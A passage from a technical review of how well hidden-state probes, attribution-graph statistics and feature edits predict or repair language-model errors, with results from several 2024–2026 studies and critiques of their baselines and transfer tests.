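Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, made similar comparisons on code written mainly by diffusion language models. For each programming problem with both passing and failing attempts, they calculated how often a probe ranked a passing attempt above a failing one, then averaged across problems.

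| Model | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder 7B | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy), 0.798 (probability of the program with its tokens masked) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from start to finish | 0.677 | 0.703 (token probabilities) |

The probe's lead of 0.004 on DiffuCoder means very little. The comparison covers 95 attempts at only 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe. They don't report a predictor that combines the probe with the confidence score. Even when the two do equally well, combining them can improve predictions if they make different mistakes, so these results don't show that the probe adds nothing.

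Another experiment shows that DiffuCoder's hidden states reflect more than length or style. Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared those that still passed their tests with those that failed. The probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.670 on one collection and 0.692 on another. Without a confidence score for the same programs, we can't tell whether token probabilities would also have detected the failures.

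Even a signal that distinguishes answers to the same question may add nothing once agreement between samples is known. Kirin found that after several of Ouro's responses to a question were finished, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about when to abstain over a baseline that included how many of the responses agreed.

### Questions alone as a baseline

Kazei compared question-only baselines with probes that use a small model's hidden state before it writes anything, so there was no answer length to control for. On Kazei's own question set, the probe for Qwen3 1.7B scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the best baseline overall and 3.0 points higher on questions about events before the model's training ended. It scored 2.5 points lower on the obscure questions among these, but all three differences are within the noise.

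The result was different on public question sets. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3 4B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain why the lead was largest for Llama, because Qwen3 4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B.

Refusals explain only a little of the Llama probe's lead. Kazei counted a refusal as an incorrect answer, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so its probe could have scored well by predicting refusals. But with the refusals removed, its lead was still 20.8 points. Kazei suggests that training may be responsible, because Llama 3's developers taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 don't describe such training. No one has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without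 refusal training.

Kazei calculates these leads by subtracting one predictor's accuracy from the other's without combining the two, so they don't measure how much the hidden states add to the baseline. The difference can hide a real contribution. For example, on Ouro's second set of logic questions, the hidden states and the baseline had almost the same AUROC but did better together. The difference can also exaggerate the contribution, because the baselines leave out the model's confidence. The forward pass that produces the probe's hidden state also gives the probabilities of the first answer token, so a fair baseline would include their entropy. Part of Llama's 25-point lead may come from information that this entropy already provides.

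### Long mathematical solutions

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested much longer outputs in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had Qwen3 4B and 8B write 144,000 solutions each to hard mathematics problems. Their text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checks or retracts something, where the final answer appears, and the number and length of sentences. It predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

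A probe that follows the hidden states through the solution had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, with intervals that exclude zero. When Subhnil and colleagues removed the part of the probe's score that solution length, difficulty, problem source and the form of the answer could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. Hidden states thus contain information beyond these variables, but some of the gain over the text features could come from confidence, because those features don't include token probabilities.

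Length was a stronger competitor when the task was to find where a solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model continue from various points several times. They defined the failing step as the one after which no tested point led to a correct answer in more than 10% of continuations. They then compared a probe trained to find this step with a rule that uses only the number of steps L:

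predicted step = f · (L − 1), rounded

The rule uses a single constant, f, taken from other problems. If f is 0.75, the rule always picks step 14 in a solution with 20 steps. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the probe. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs.

The rule does well because these failures tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through. But in about a third of cases, exactly one of the two methods was close enough, so a predictor that combined the probe with length might do better than either. Subhnil and colleagues didn't test one. When they averaged five probes, the average beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.0, although a version with different training weights didn't clearly beat it. The labels are also noisy, because they depend on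 4 to 16 continuations at each point.

### Why the gains differ

Much of the difference in gain between tasks comes from how much room the baseline leaves for improvement. The largest possible gain is 1 minus the baseline's AUROC. Dividing the actual gain by this maximum gives the share of the possible improvement that hidden states achieve. The shares below are calculated from the published figures.

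| Test | Baseline | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Recall by identifier group, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.809 | 0.029 | 15% |
| Multiple choice with full response, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice with full response, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.039 | 17% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen3 4B and 8B | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.034 to 0.041 | 15% to 18% |
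| Logic, Ouro | 0.681 | 0.053 | 17% |
| GSM8K, Ouro | 0.620 | 0.059 | 16% |
| Logic, another version of Ouro | 0.689 | 0.021 | 7% |

The gains differ by a factor of more than 30, but all except one of the shares are close to 16%. This similarity is partly luck, because the intervals are wide. The share for Qwen's recall task could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, and none of the three results for Ouro clearly differs from zero. Still, the table gives no reason to think that hidden states are informative about multiple-choice answers but useless for recalled identifiers, because the baseline left almost no room for improvement on recall.

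Small tests also give the impression that hidden states add nothing. The interval for Ouro on logic questions extends to 0.109, so the true gain could be larger than any in the table. Qwen's multiple-choice test had 318 wrong answers, enough to establish a gain of 0.029.

Some real differences between models probably remain. Kazei's results for Llama and Qwen differ by more than sampling error would explain, and the baseline was of the same kind for both. But when Li, Ma and Wang compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, the hidden states closed nearly the same share of the gap in both. If Llama's training makes its hidden states more informative about correctness, the advantage may largely disappear when the baseline includes token probabilities and agreement between samples.

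### The missing test of graph statistics

All of these gains come from adding hidden states. No published study appears to have tested attribution-graph statistics in the same way. The studies of arithmetic, code, retrieved documents and images compared their detectors with separate scores, but none fitted a predictor to difficulty, length and confidence and then added the graph statistics.

The nearest result uses the transcoders that attribution graphs are built from, but not the graphs. Subhnil and colleagues took one wrong solution to each problem and tried to tell whether the model almost never solves that problem or had a reasonable chance until a particular step. They added up each transcoder feature's activation over the whole solution, in six layers, and trained a classifier on the totals. Their twelve baselines used various combinations of the question, its difficulty, solution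 lengths, the text of the solution and token probabilities.

| Model | Transcoder features | Hidden states from the same layers | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.618 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.666 |

Here the transcoder features beat a strong baseline by about 0.05, while hidden states processed in the same way fell short of it. This suggests that transcoders can make some information easier for a simple classifier to use, which is encouraging for detectors built on interpretability tools. But the classifier had 983,040 transcoder features, at least 40 times as many inputs as with hidden states, and Subhnil and colleagues didn't test a random expansion of the same size. The result also relies on what individual features respond to, which graph statistics discard. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the classifier was predicting how hard the problem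 was for the model, not whether an answer was correct.

*Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (2026) combines graph measurements with confidence, although it doesn't present its graphs as traces of influence inside a language model. A logistic regression on the graph measurements detected a transformer's errors with an AUROC of 0.699, and adding confidence raised this to 0.841. The comparison doesn't include confidence alone, so it doesn't show how much the graph measurements add to confidence.

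For CRV, the closest evidence is still its AUROC of 0.896 on arithmetic without the global statistics, compared with 0.76 for the best confidence score. A gap that large is unlikely to disappear entirely, but a proper test would add the graph statistics to the stronger baselines suggested earlier, including a well-tuned probe. If the graph statistics improved predictions based on confidence but not those based on hidden states, they wouldn't be worth computing to detect errors.

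The released data may be large enough for this test. GSM8K has about 580 steps marked wrong. If every step were used once as test data, the margin of error would probably be about 0.01 to 0.02 either way, judging by the intervals in the studies above. Suppose a baseline built mainly on text length scored 0.73, as the count of active features seems to. If graph statistics closed 16% of the gap between that and a perfect score, as hidden states typically did, they would add about 0.04, which is enough to detect. The main obstacle would be the labels, because nearly half of the solutions with a step marked wrong still reached the right answer.

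## Transfer to new tasks, programming languages and models

Nearly all the detectors described so far were tested on the kind of output they were trained on. In practice, detectors will have to work on tasks that have no labelled errors. If graph statistics reflect something general about faulty computation, a classifier trained on one task should work on another.

### From arithmetic to word problems

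Zhao and colleagues trained CRV on each of their three datasets and tested it on the other two. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best competing score | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

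CRV loses most of its advantage on a new task. Its AUROC averages 0.56 over the six transfers, compared with 0.80 when the training and test tasks match. CRV beats the best competing score only in the transfer from arithmetic to Boolean, by 0.03 on a test set with about 50 errors. On GSM8K, the arithmetic-trained version does worse than the energy score, which needs no training.

Two of the scores are below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The 0.46 on Boolean steps could easily be due to chance. The 0.44 on GSM8K is about two standard errors below 0.5 if the test set had 115 errors, so some statistics associated with errors in logic may be associated with correct steps in word problems.

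Transfer is best between the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, which are also the most alike. Both consist of nested expressions, their instructions differ by one word, and the model lays out its solutions in much the same way. The statistics that transfer could therefore reflect the layout of a solution, or how far it has progressed, rather than errors in it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have distinct structural patterns, but the choice of classifier might explain part of the drop. Gradient boosting splits its data at fixed values. If it learned from arithmetic that steps with more than 500,000 active features are more likely to be wrong, that split would be useless on GSM8K, where nearly every step has more than that. Logistic regression is less vulnerable, because adding the same amount to every count shifts every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.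 Researchers could convert each statistic to its rank within its task, which requires no labels, and repeat the test. If transfer improved, the tasks would differ partly in scale and not only in their patterns of error.

### Training on all three tasks

A classifier trained on all three datasets together does nearly as well on arithmetic as one trained only on arithmetic, and it equals the GSM8K-only classifier on GSM8K. It does much worse on Boolean steps, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.76 for the Boolean-only classifier. The combined training data contain about 1,500 arithmetic errors and only 200 Boolean ones, so the classifier probably learned mostly from arithmetic.

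With the other two datasets, the AUROC on GSM8K rose by only 0.004, far less than the margin of error, and the AUPR fell from 0.143 to 0.127. These results give little support to Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that GSM8K may benefit from the other datasets.

A classifier trained jointly on several tasks can do well even if errors look different in each one, because it can recognise the task and apply a separate rule to it. If wrong arithmetic steps had dense graphs and wrong word-problem steps had sparse ones, a detector trained on either task would rank the other's steps backwards. A decision tree trained on both could still do well by using text length to tell the tasks apart, then flagging dense graphs among the short texts and sparse graphs among the long ones. Training on two tasks and testing on the third would better show whether errors look alike across tasks, but Zhao and colleagues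 don't report this.

### Between programming languages

He and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CodeCircuit with Python, Java and C++.

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Java | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C++ | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Best baseline | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The paper argues that code errors show "universal structural pathologies", on the grounds that every transferred detector beat the highest-token-probability baseline. That baseline is not the strongest in any of the three languages. The transferred detectors beat the best baseline by 0.01 to 0.05 on Python and Java. On C++, the Java-trained detector matches the best baseline, Chain-of-Embedding, and the Python-trained detector scores below it.

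When CodeCircuit is tested on a programming language it wasn't trained on, it loses on average about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. It then has to flag 88% to 96% of the correct lines to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The Python results may not differ from guessing. The Python dataset has only about 260 wrong lines, and if a fifth of them were in the test set, the standard error would be about 0.04.

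The remaining transfer could have causes other than a shared sign of error. He and colleagues used the same programming tasks in all three languages, so a classifier could learn from the Python data which tasks are hard and apply that to the Java versions. They also used the same labelling rule, which puts most wrong lines late in a program, so text length alone could account for AUROCs of around 0.6 in any of the languages. The results suggest that most of what CodeCircuit learns is specific to one language, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of universality.

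Guo and colleagues found differences between the graphs of correct and wrong answers that had the same direction in all three question collections. This result is more encouraging, but the collections all contain the same kind of question, so they are much more alike than arithmetic and word problems are.

### Hidden-state probes on new datasets

Probes also have trouble transferring to new tasks. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun puzzles, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On trivia, pronouns and mathematics, a probe on the answer's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 when trained and tested on the same dataset.

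Most probes also had an AUROC above 0.5 on other datasets, but little of this transfer was left when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of a simple measure, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The exceptions were datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense, so the results don't clearly show that models represent truth in a general way. Orgad and colleagues also raised the transfer scores by reversing any probe whose AUROC was below 0.5, so that 0.40 counted as 0.60. Someone using the probe on a new task without labels wouldn't know that the ranking needed reversing.

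Classifiers that use individual neurons transfer no better. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) scored each MLP neuron by its activation times the length of its output vector, then trained classifiers that select a small set of neurons. It covered five models and six subjects, including law, finance, science and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the subject they were trained on, and 0.563 when they were tested on other subjects. The paper concludes that different subjects involve different neurons. However, when a classifier was retrained on the same subject with a new random seed, the two sets of selected neurons overlapped by less than half, so selecting different neurons doesn't prove that the mechanism is different. The subjects also differ in format. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and a mistake there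 is not a hallucination in the usual sense.

Other signals transfer much better. *TriLens* (2026) trains a probe on the entropy of the logit lens's prediction at every layer and compares it on four benchmarks with two other trained detectors, ICR Probe and SAPLMA (the classifier by Azaria and Mitchell mentioned earlier). The table compares these results with the ones above. The averages for CRV and CodeCircuit, and the last column, are calculated from the published scores.

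| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset | Share of the gain over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.91 | 0.85 | 86% |
| ICR Probe | 0.83 | 0.74 | 73% |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.68 | 64% |
| CodeCircuit | 0.73 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Hallucination neurons | 0.78 | 0.56 | 22% |
| CRV | 0.80 | 0.56 | 19% |

Comparing TriLens with CRV isn't fair, because the TriLens benchmarks include several similar question-answering sets, while CRV had to transfer between logic, arithmetic and word problems. Transfer depends heavily on how similar the datasets are. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral 7B scored 0.95 on one set of questions about research abstracts and 0.74 on a related set, but 0.50 and 0.47 on two sets of exam questions. Scores can drop even between datasets for the same task. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) lost 0.10 to 0.17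 when they moved from one collection of summaries to another, although they held up well on question answering.

How much a detector learns from its training set may also affect how well it transfers. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) compared attention-based detectors across six data sources. RAUQ and INTRYGUE lost at most 0.01 on new sources. Detectors that use the training data to choose attention heads or a layer lost more. TOHA, which measures the shape of an attention graph, lost 0.06, and Lookback Lens lost 0.15, falling to 0.51. Each source had only about 150 test examples, so the small differences are uncertain.

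Thresholds can fail on new data even when the ranking carries over. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.06 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.05 for flagging every answer.

### Checking for a known intermediate step

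*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that internal signals can still predict correctness when conditions change. Its main method, counterfactual simulation, requires knowing how the model solves a task when it succeeds.

One of their tasks is to complete a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob were working at the shop. Bob decided to give a book to". The answer is the name that isn't repeated, Alice. Earlier research had found that models solve this by computing an intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues test for that variable in three steps:

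1. They find the part of the hidden state that holds the variable. To do so, they search for a set of directions such that copying the values along them from one prompt into another changes the answer as the variable predicts. They use only prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. For a new prompt, they copy the same part of its hidden state into several old prompts. If the new prompt's variable is "first", each old prompt should now produce its own first name.
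3. The score is the share of old prompts that produce the predicted answer. If nine out of ten do, the score is 0.9.

They then changed the prompts in ways that kept the task the same but lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for three of their tasks, using the best version of each method.

| Test | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token |
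|---|---|---|---|
| Names, original prompts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Names written in Chinese | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Is a price within a range? Original prompts | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Different currency sign | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Which country is a city in? Original prompts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on prices, but it lost most of its predictive power when the currency sign changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten altered tests. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the part of the hidden state that holds the price variables, its AUROC still fell from 0.96 to 0.69 with the new currency sign.

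CRV's classifier learns from labelled errors which statistics tend to accompany mistakes, whereas counterfactual simulation needs no labelled errors and tests whether a particular variable has the effect it should. This difference could matter in the price task, for example, where the model seems to compare the price with the lower limit and skip the upper limit if the first comparison settles the answer. Some correct answers therefore require one comparison and others two, so the size of a graph or its longest path could vary without any error.

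But the method is much less general than a graph statistic, because someone has to work out the right variable for each task. A detector built for names can't be applied to prices. The altered prompts kept the task the same, so this transfer is easier than transfer from arithmetic to GSM8K. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the only known mechanism was the one for choosing a lettered option. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 on the original prompts, slightly below the 0.81 for confidence.

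Falsehoods the model has learned could also pass the test. If a model has stored the wrong country for a city, copying the variable that holds the country into other prompts should produce the same wrong country. The variable would have its expected effect, so the wrong answer would look correct.

### Circuit stability

A model's circuits may also show which kinds of problem it will handle badly. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares the circuits a model uses for different versions of one task. For each connection e between the model's components, he measures its average importance:

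c(e) = average of (loss with e disabled − loss with e intact)

He ranks all the connections by importance for each version, then computes the rank correlation between versions. A high correlation means that the model relies on mostly the same connections for both.

In Gemma 2 2B, Sun compared 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. At a correlation cutoff of 0.6, these formed about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. The order also affected the model's accuracy, which was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one and 47% when it came after. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed a single group, so the number of circuits counted as different depends heavily on the cutoff.

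A model's circuit can change without its performance getting worse. In the small model phi-1.5, adding parentheses to Boolean expressions changed the circuit whether or not the expressions contained "and" and "or". Accuracy fell by 40% on expressions that used only "not", but stayed about the same on the others. Sun's explanation is that parentheses can change the meaning of expressions with "and", so a different circuit is appropriate there. Judging whether a new circuit is appropriate requires knowledge of the task, which a detector based only on circuit similarity wouldn't have.

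Sun's measure averages over many problems to predict accuracy on a type of problem, so it can't flag a single wrong answer. But it suggests a reason for CRV's poor transfer. If a model relies on different connections when the same sum is written in a different order, it may well use different ones for arithmetic than for word problems. Researchers could test this by checking whether CRV transfers better between tasks with more similar circuits.

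### Other models, larger models and reasoning models

A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another. *CHORD* (2026) tested three kinds of trained detector on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, whose hidden states have the same length. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on, but its accuracy was close to chance on the others. This makes sense because each model learns its own directions during training, so the 200th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 200th in another's.

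Detectors based on outputs can transfer better. GURI, from *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), outperformed another trained detector in 17 of 18 transfers between models. But when both the model and the dataset changed, it was no better on average than the new model's confidence.

Graph statistics might transfer between models more easily, since density, for example, has the same definition in every model. But 32 of CRV's 55 statistics are counts for individual layers, so its classifier can't be applied directly to a model with a different number of layers. The other statistics may also mean different things in models of different sizes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used only correct outputs to trace how two Gemma 3 models store and retrieve information. Activity was spread over ten layers in the model with 1 billion parameters, while the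 model with 4 billion had a hub near the end of the network. A classifier that had learned to treat hubs as a sign of error in the smaller model could flag correct answers from the larger one as wrong.

The graph detectors discussed here were built for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, mostly released in 2024. Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more, or for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The computation required is one obstacle. Huang and colleagues tested their method on a 13-billion-parameter model but not on a 70-billion one for this reason, even though the method needs no attribution graphs.

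Zhao and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, because searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step. No published study appears to have tested a graph-statistic error detector on a larger model or on this kind of long reasoning. Guo and colleagues compared graphs from Qwen3 8B, which has an optional reasoning mode but is still a small model.

Attribution graphs can be built for reasoning models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced a point where a reasoning model was about to write "Wait" and reconsider, and found that the largest contributions came from features that promote such words. The study explains the backtracking but doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. A detector for reasoning models would have to distinguish an error the model is about to fix from one that will reach the final answer. A classifier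 trained on CRV's data can't have learned this distinction, because those solutions end at the first wrong step.

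## Experiments that alter the internal features

A statistic can predict errors without contributing to them. Suppose a feature responds to long expressions, and a model makes more mistakes on those. The feature would be more active on wrong answers, but switching it off wouldn't correct any of them. To find out whether a feature affects the answer, researchers have to change only that feature and see whether the answer changes.

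The edit itself is simple. If a feature has activation a at some token and output direction d, then replacing the hidden state h with

h′ = h + (τ − a) d

gives the feature the new activation τ. Setting τ to 0 switches the feature off, and setting it above a amplifies the feature. But almost any disturbance changes some of a model's answers, so a few corrected errors prove little. A convincing experiment also reports how often the edit works, how often the same edit works on randomly chosen features, and how many correct answers it breaks.

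### Three repaired errors

Zhao and colleagues corrected the mistake described earlier by editing one feature. Llama had multiplied 7 by 14 too early when solving (7*((5+9)+7)). CRV flagged the faulty step, and the most important statistics showed an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this activation to last-layer feature 91814, which they associate with multiplication. They reran the solution up to the error and held the feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

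The feature is in the last layer, so it can affect only the choice of the next token. The faulty step starts with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so switching the feature off probably did much the same as lowering the score of the word "Multiply" by hand. The repair doesn't explain why the model was about to multiply at that point.

In the second repair, Zhao and colleagues amplified a multiplication feature instead of suppressing one. The model had subtracted 41 from −1 on (-(5+(4*9))), and after the change it multiplied −1 by 41. A multiplication signal was too strong in the first error and too weak in the second. Someone who knows the correct next step can tell which way to adjust the signal, but CRV's classifier can't show this because it doesn't use the features' meanings.

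He and colleagues repaired the binary search described earlier, in which Gemma wrote `high = mid`. With that line, a search for 3 in a list containing only 5 never ends, because `high` stays at 0 and the loop repeats. When they switched off a middle-layer feature that they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` instead. They also mention repairs by amplifying features for variable binding, but give no examples or numbers.

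Neither study reports how many errors the researchers tried to repair, how often they succeeded, how editing random features compares, or how many correct outputs the same edit would break. Both studies present the repairs as proofs of concept, and Zhao and colleagues add that theirs is not a general-purpose solution.

### From one feature to a graph statistic

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CRV's structural signatures are causally involved in errors. What they changed, however, was a feature and not a structural statistic such as density. Suppose a graph has N nodes and E edges, and a repair removes one node with the average number of edges, 2E/N. The density afterwards is

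(E − 2E/N) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) = E / (N(N − 1))

which is exactly what it was before. An error can therefore disappear while the density stays the same. The toy graph earlier showed the reverse, with a pruning decision changing the density but not the model's computation.

Nobody can edit density directly, because it summarises many nodes and edges. Researchers could approximate this with many different edits that each change density by the same amount, then check whether the error rate changes in the same way whichever features they edit. They could also recompute CRV's score after each successful repair. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the score fell.

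### Repairs and damage in larger tests

Larger experiments suggest that successful repairs are rare. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on the Python exercises in MBPP. They looked for a feature that was often active before the model wrote a correct program and seldom active before it wrote a wrong one. Adding a fixed amount of this feature's direction to the hidden state corrected 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones.

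At those rates, the edit fixes more programs than it breaks only if more than 78% of the programs were already wrong. Tahimic and Cheng therefore suggest applying it only when another feature predicts an error. But only 70.3% of the programs flagged by that feature are wrong. If the edit's rates were the same for flagged programs, editing 1,000 of them would fix about 28 and break about 44.

Tahimic and Cheng did not steer the model with the feature that best predicted wrong programs, which was in a different layer from the one used for the edit. Their results therefore don't show whether that feature affects errors.

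They also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction used for the edit. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. But the model produced comments or empty text in place of the working code, which suggests that the direction is necessary for writing code at all, rather than specifically for writing it correctly.

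In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested many more features, using Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The team then discarded features that mostly tracked the answer letter, the prompt's layout, the order of the options or the topic. They edited the 55 most promising remaining features one at a time, on the test prompts where each was most active.

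| Tokens edited | Features | Edits | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 7 | 4 |
| End of prompt | Selected | 2,500 | 2 | 9 |
| End of prompt | Random | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |
| End of prompt | HalluSAE | 3,650 | 5 | 9 |

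Editing the selected features on the question and option tokens together corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The interval for the difference excludes zero, so the selected features had slightly more influence than random ones. But the same edits made 36 correct answers wrong and corrected only 35 wrong ones.

The effects were also unstable. Amplifying a selected feature more strongly gave a steadily larger effect in only 51.8% of cases. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the prompt's layout or the order of the options, the direction of the effect was not measurably more consistent for selected features than for random ones.

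Altering features that strongly influence the output doesn't necessarily correct wrong answers. HalluSAE is an existing method for finding features linked to hallucination. Altering the features it selected changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest competing answer by an average of 1.76 logits, about eleven times the effect of the other selected features at the same position, but the correction rate was not detectably higher. Of HalluSAE's features, 95.5% failed the check for layout, answer order and topic.

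Editing a single feature may not change the answer, because many features contribute to it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2's features for particular names on sentences that the model should finish with the right person's name. Switching off the feature for the correct name reduced that name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits, which roughly halves the odds. Odds of 50 to 1, for example, would fall to about 26 to 1, and the answer would stay the same. Even with fifteen such features off at once, the model was correct on 98% of prompts.

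An edit to one feature is therefore most likely to change the output when the model is almost undecided. If "Multiply" was only slightly ahead of "Add" in the arithmetic example, editing an unrelated feature might also have changed the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) checks for this. It edits features involved in choices such as "a" or "an" and, as a control, edits the same number of randomly chosen active features. Switching the random features off or multiplying their activations did not have the same effect. The same control would be easy to run on the arithmetic and binary-search errors.

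### Changing attention to the question and the documents

Guo and colleagues edited attention weights instead of features. Their graphs had suggested that Llama 3 8B made errors when it relied on the retrieved documents before it had properly processed the question. They made three changes while the model was answering:

- In the lower layers, they multiplied the question tokens' attention to one another by 1.5.
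- In the same layers, they halved the attention to the documents.
- In the higher layers, they multiplied the attention linking the question and the generated answer by 1.5.

As mentioned earlier, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with both helpful and misleading passages. This effect is larger and better documented than a single repaired example. However, Guo and colleagues don't explain how they chose the three factors or mention a separate set of questions for tuning them. The analysis that led to the changes used a dataset with the same name and number of questions, so they probably tested the changes on the same questions they had analyzed.

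The increase means 34 more correct answers overall, but the number of answers that went from right to wrong is unknown. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the edit corrected 34 answers and broke none, but couldn't quite be ruled out if it corrected 184 and broke 150.

The study also lacks a sham edit, such as applying the same factors to random groups of tokens. This matters because the edit may shrink the attention block's whole contribution as well as redirect attention. Guo and colleagues rescale the attention weights just before the model uses them and don't mention making them add up to 1 again. If a token gives 70% of its attention to the documents, halving that share leaves a total of 65%.

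The experiment tests a hypothesis that came from attribution graphs, but it doesn't test the graph statistics themselves. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the longest path or the density increased after the edit.

### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

If uncertainty and error came from the same features, lowering a model's entropy might also make it more accurate. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers measured entropy over the four answer letters, classed the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

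Patel and colleagues then compared the activations of sparse autoencoder features between groups of answers. They defined uncertainty features as those significantly more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and incorrectness features as those significantly more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. They put features that met both criteria in a third category, called "confounded".

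| Category | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | The most damaging single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Single features changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma |
| Both | 102 | 934 | Together, 55 chosen features raised accuracy by 1.10 points in Llama, and 39 raised it by 0.20 in Gemma |

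Switching off the same number of random features, chosen by the same rule as the confounded ones, left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged (61.96%, compared with 61.91% originally). The effect in Llama therefore depends on which features the researchers switch off. Gemma's gain is about 14 questions out of 7,000 and could easily be due to chance.

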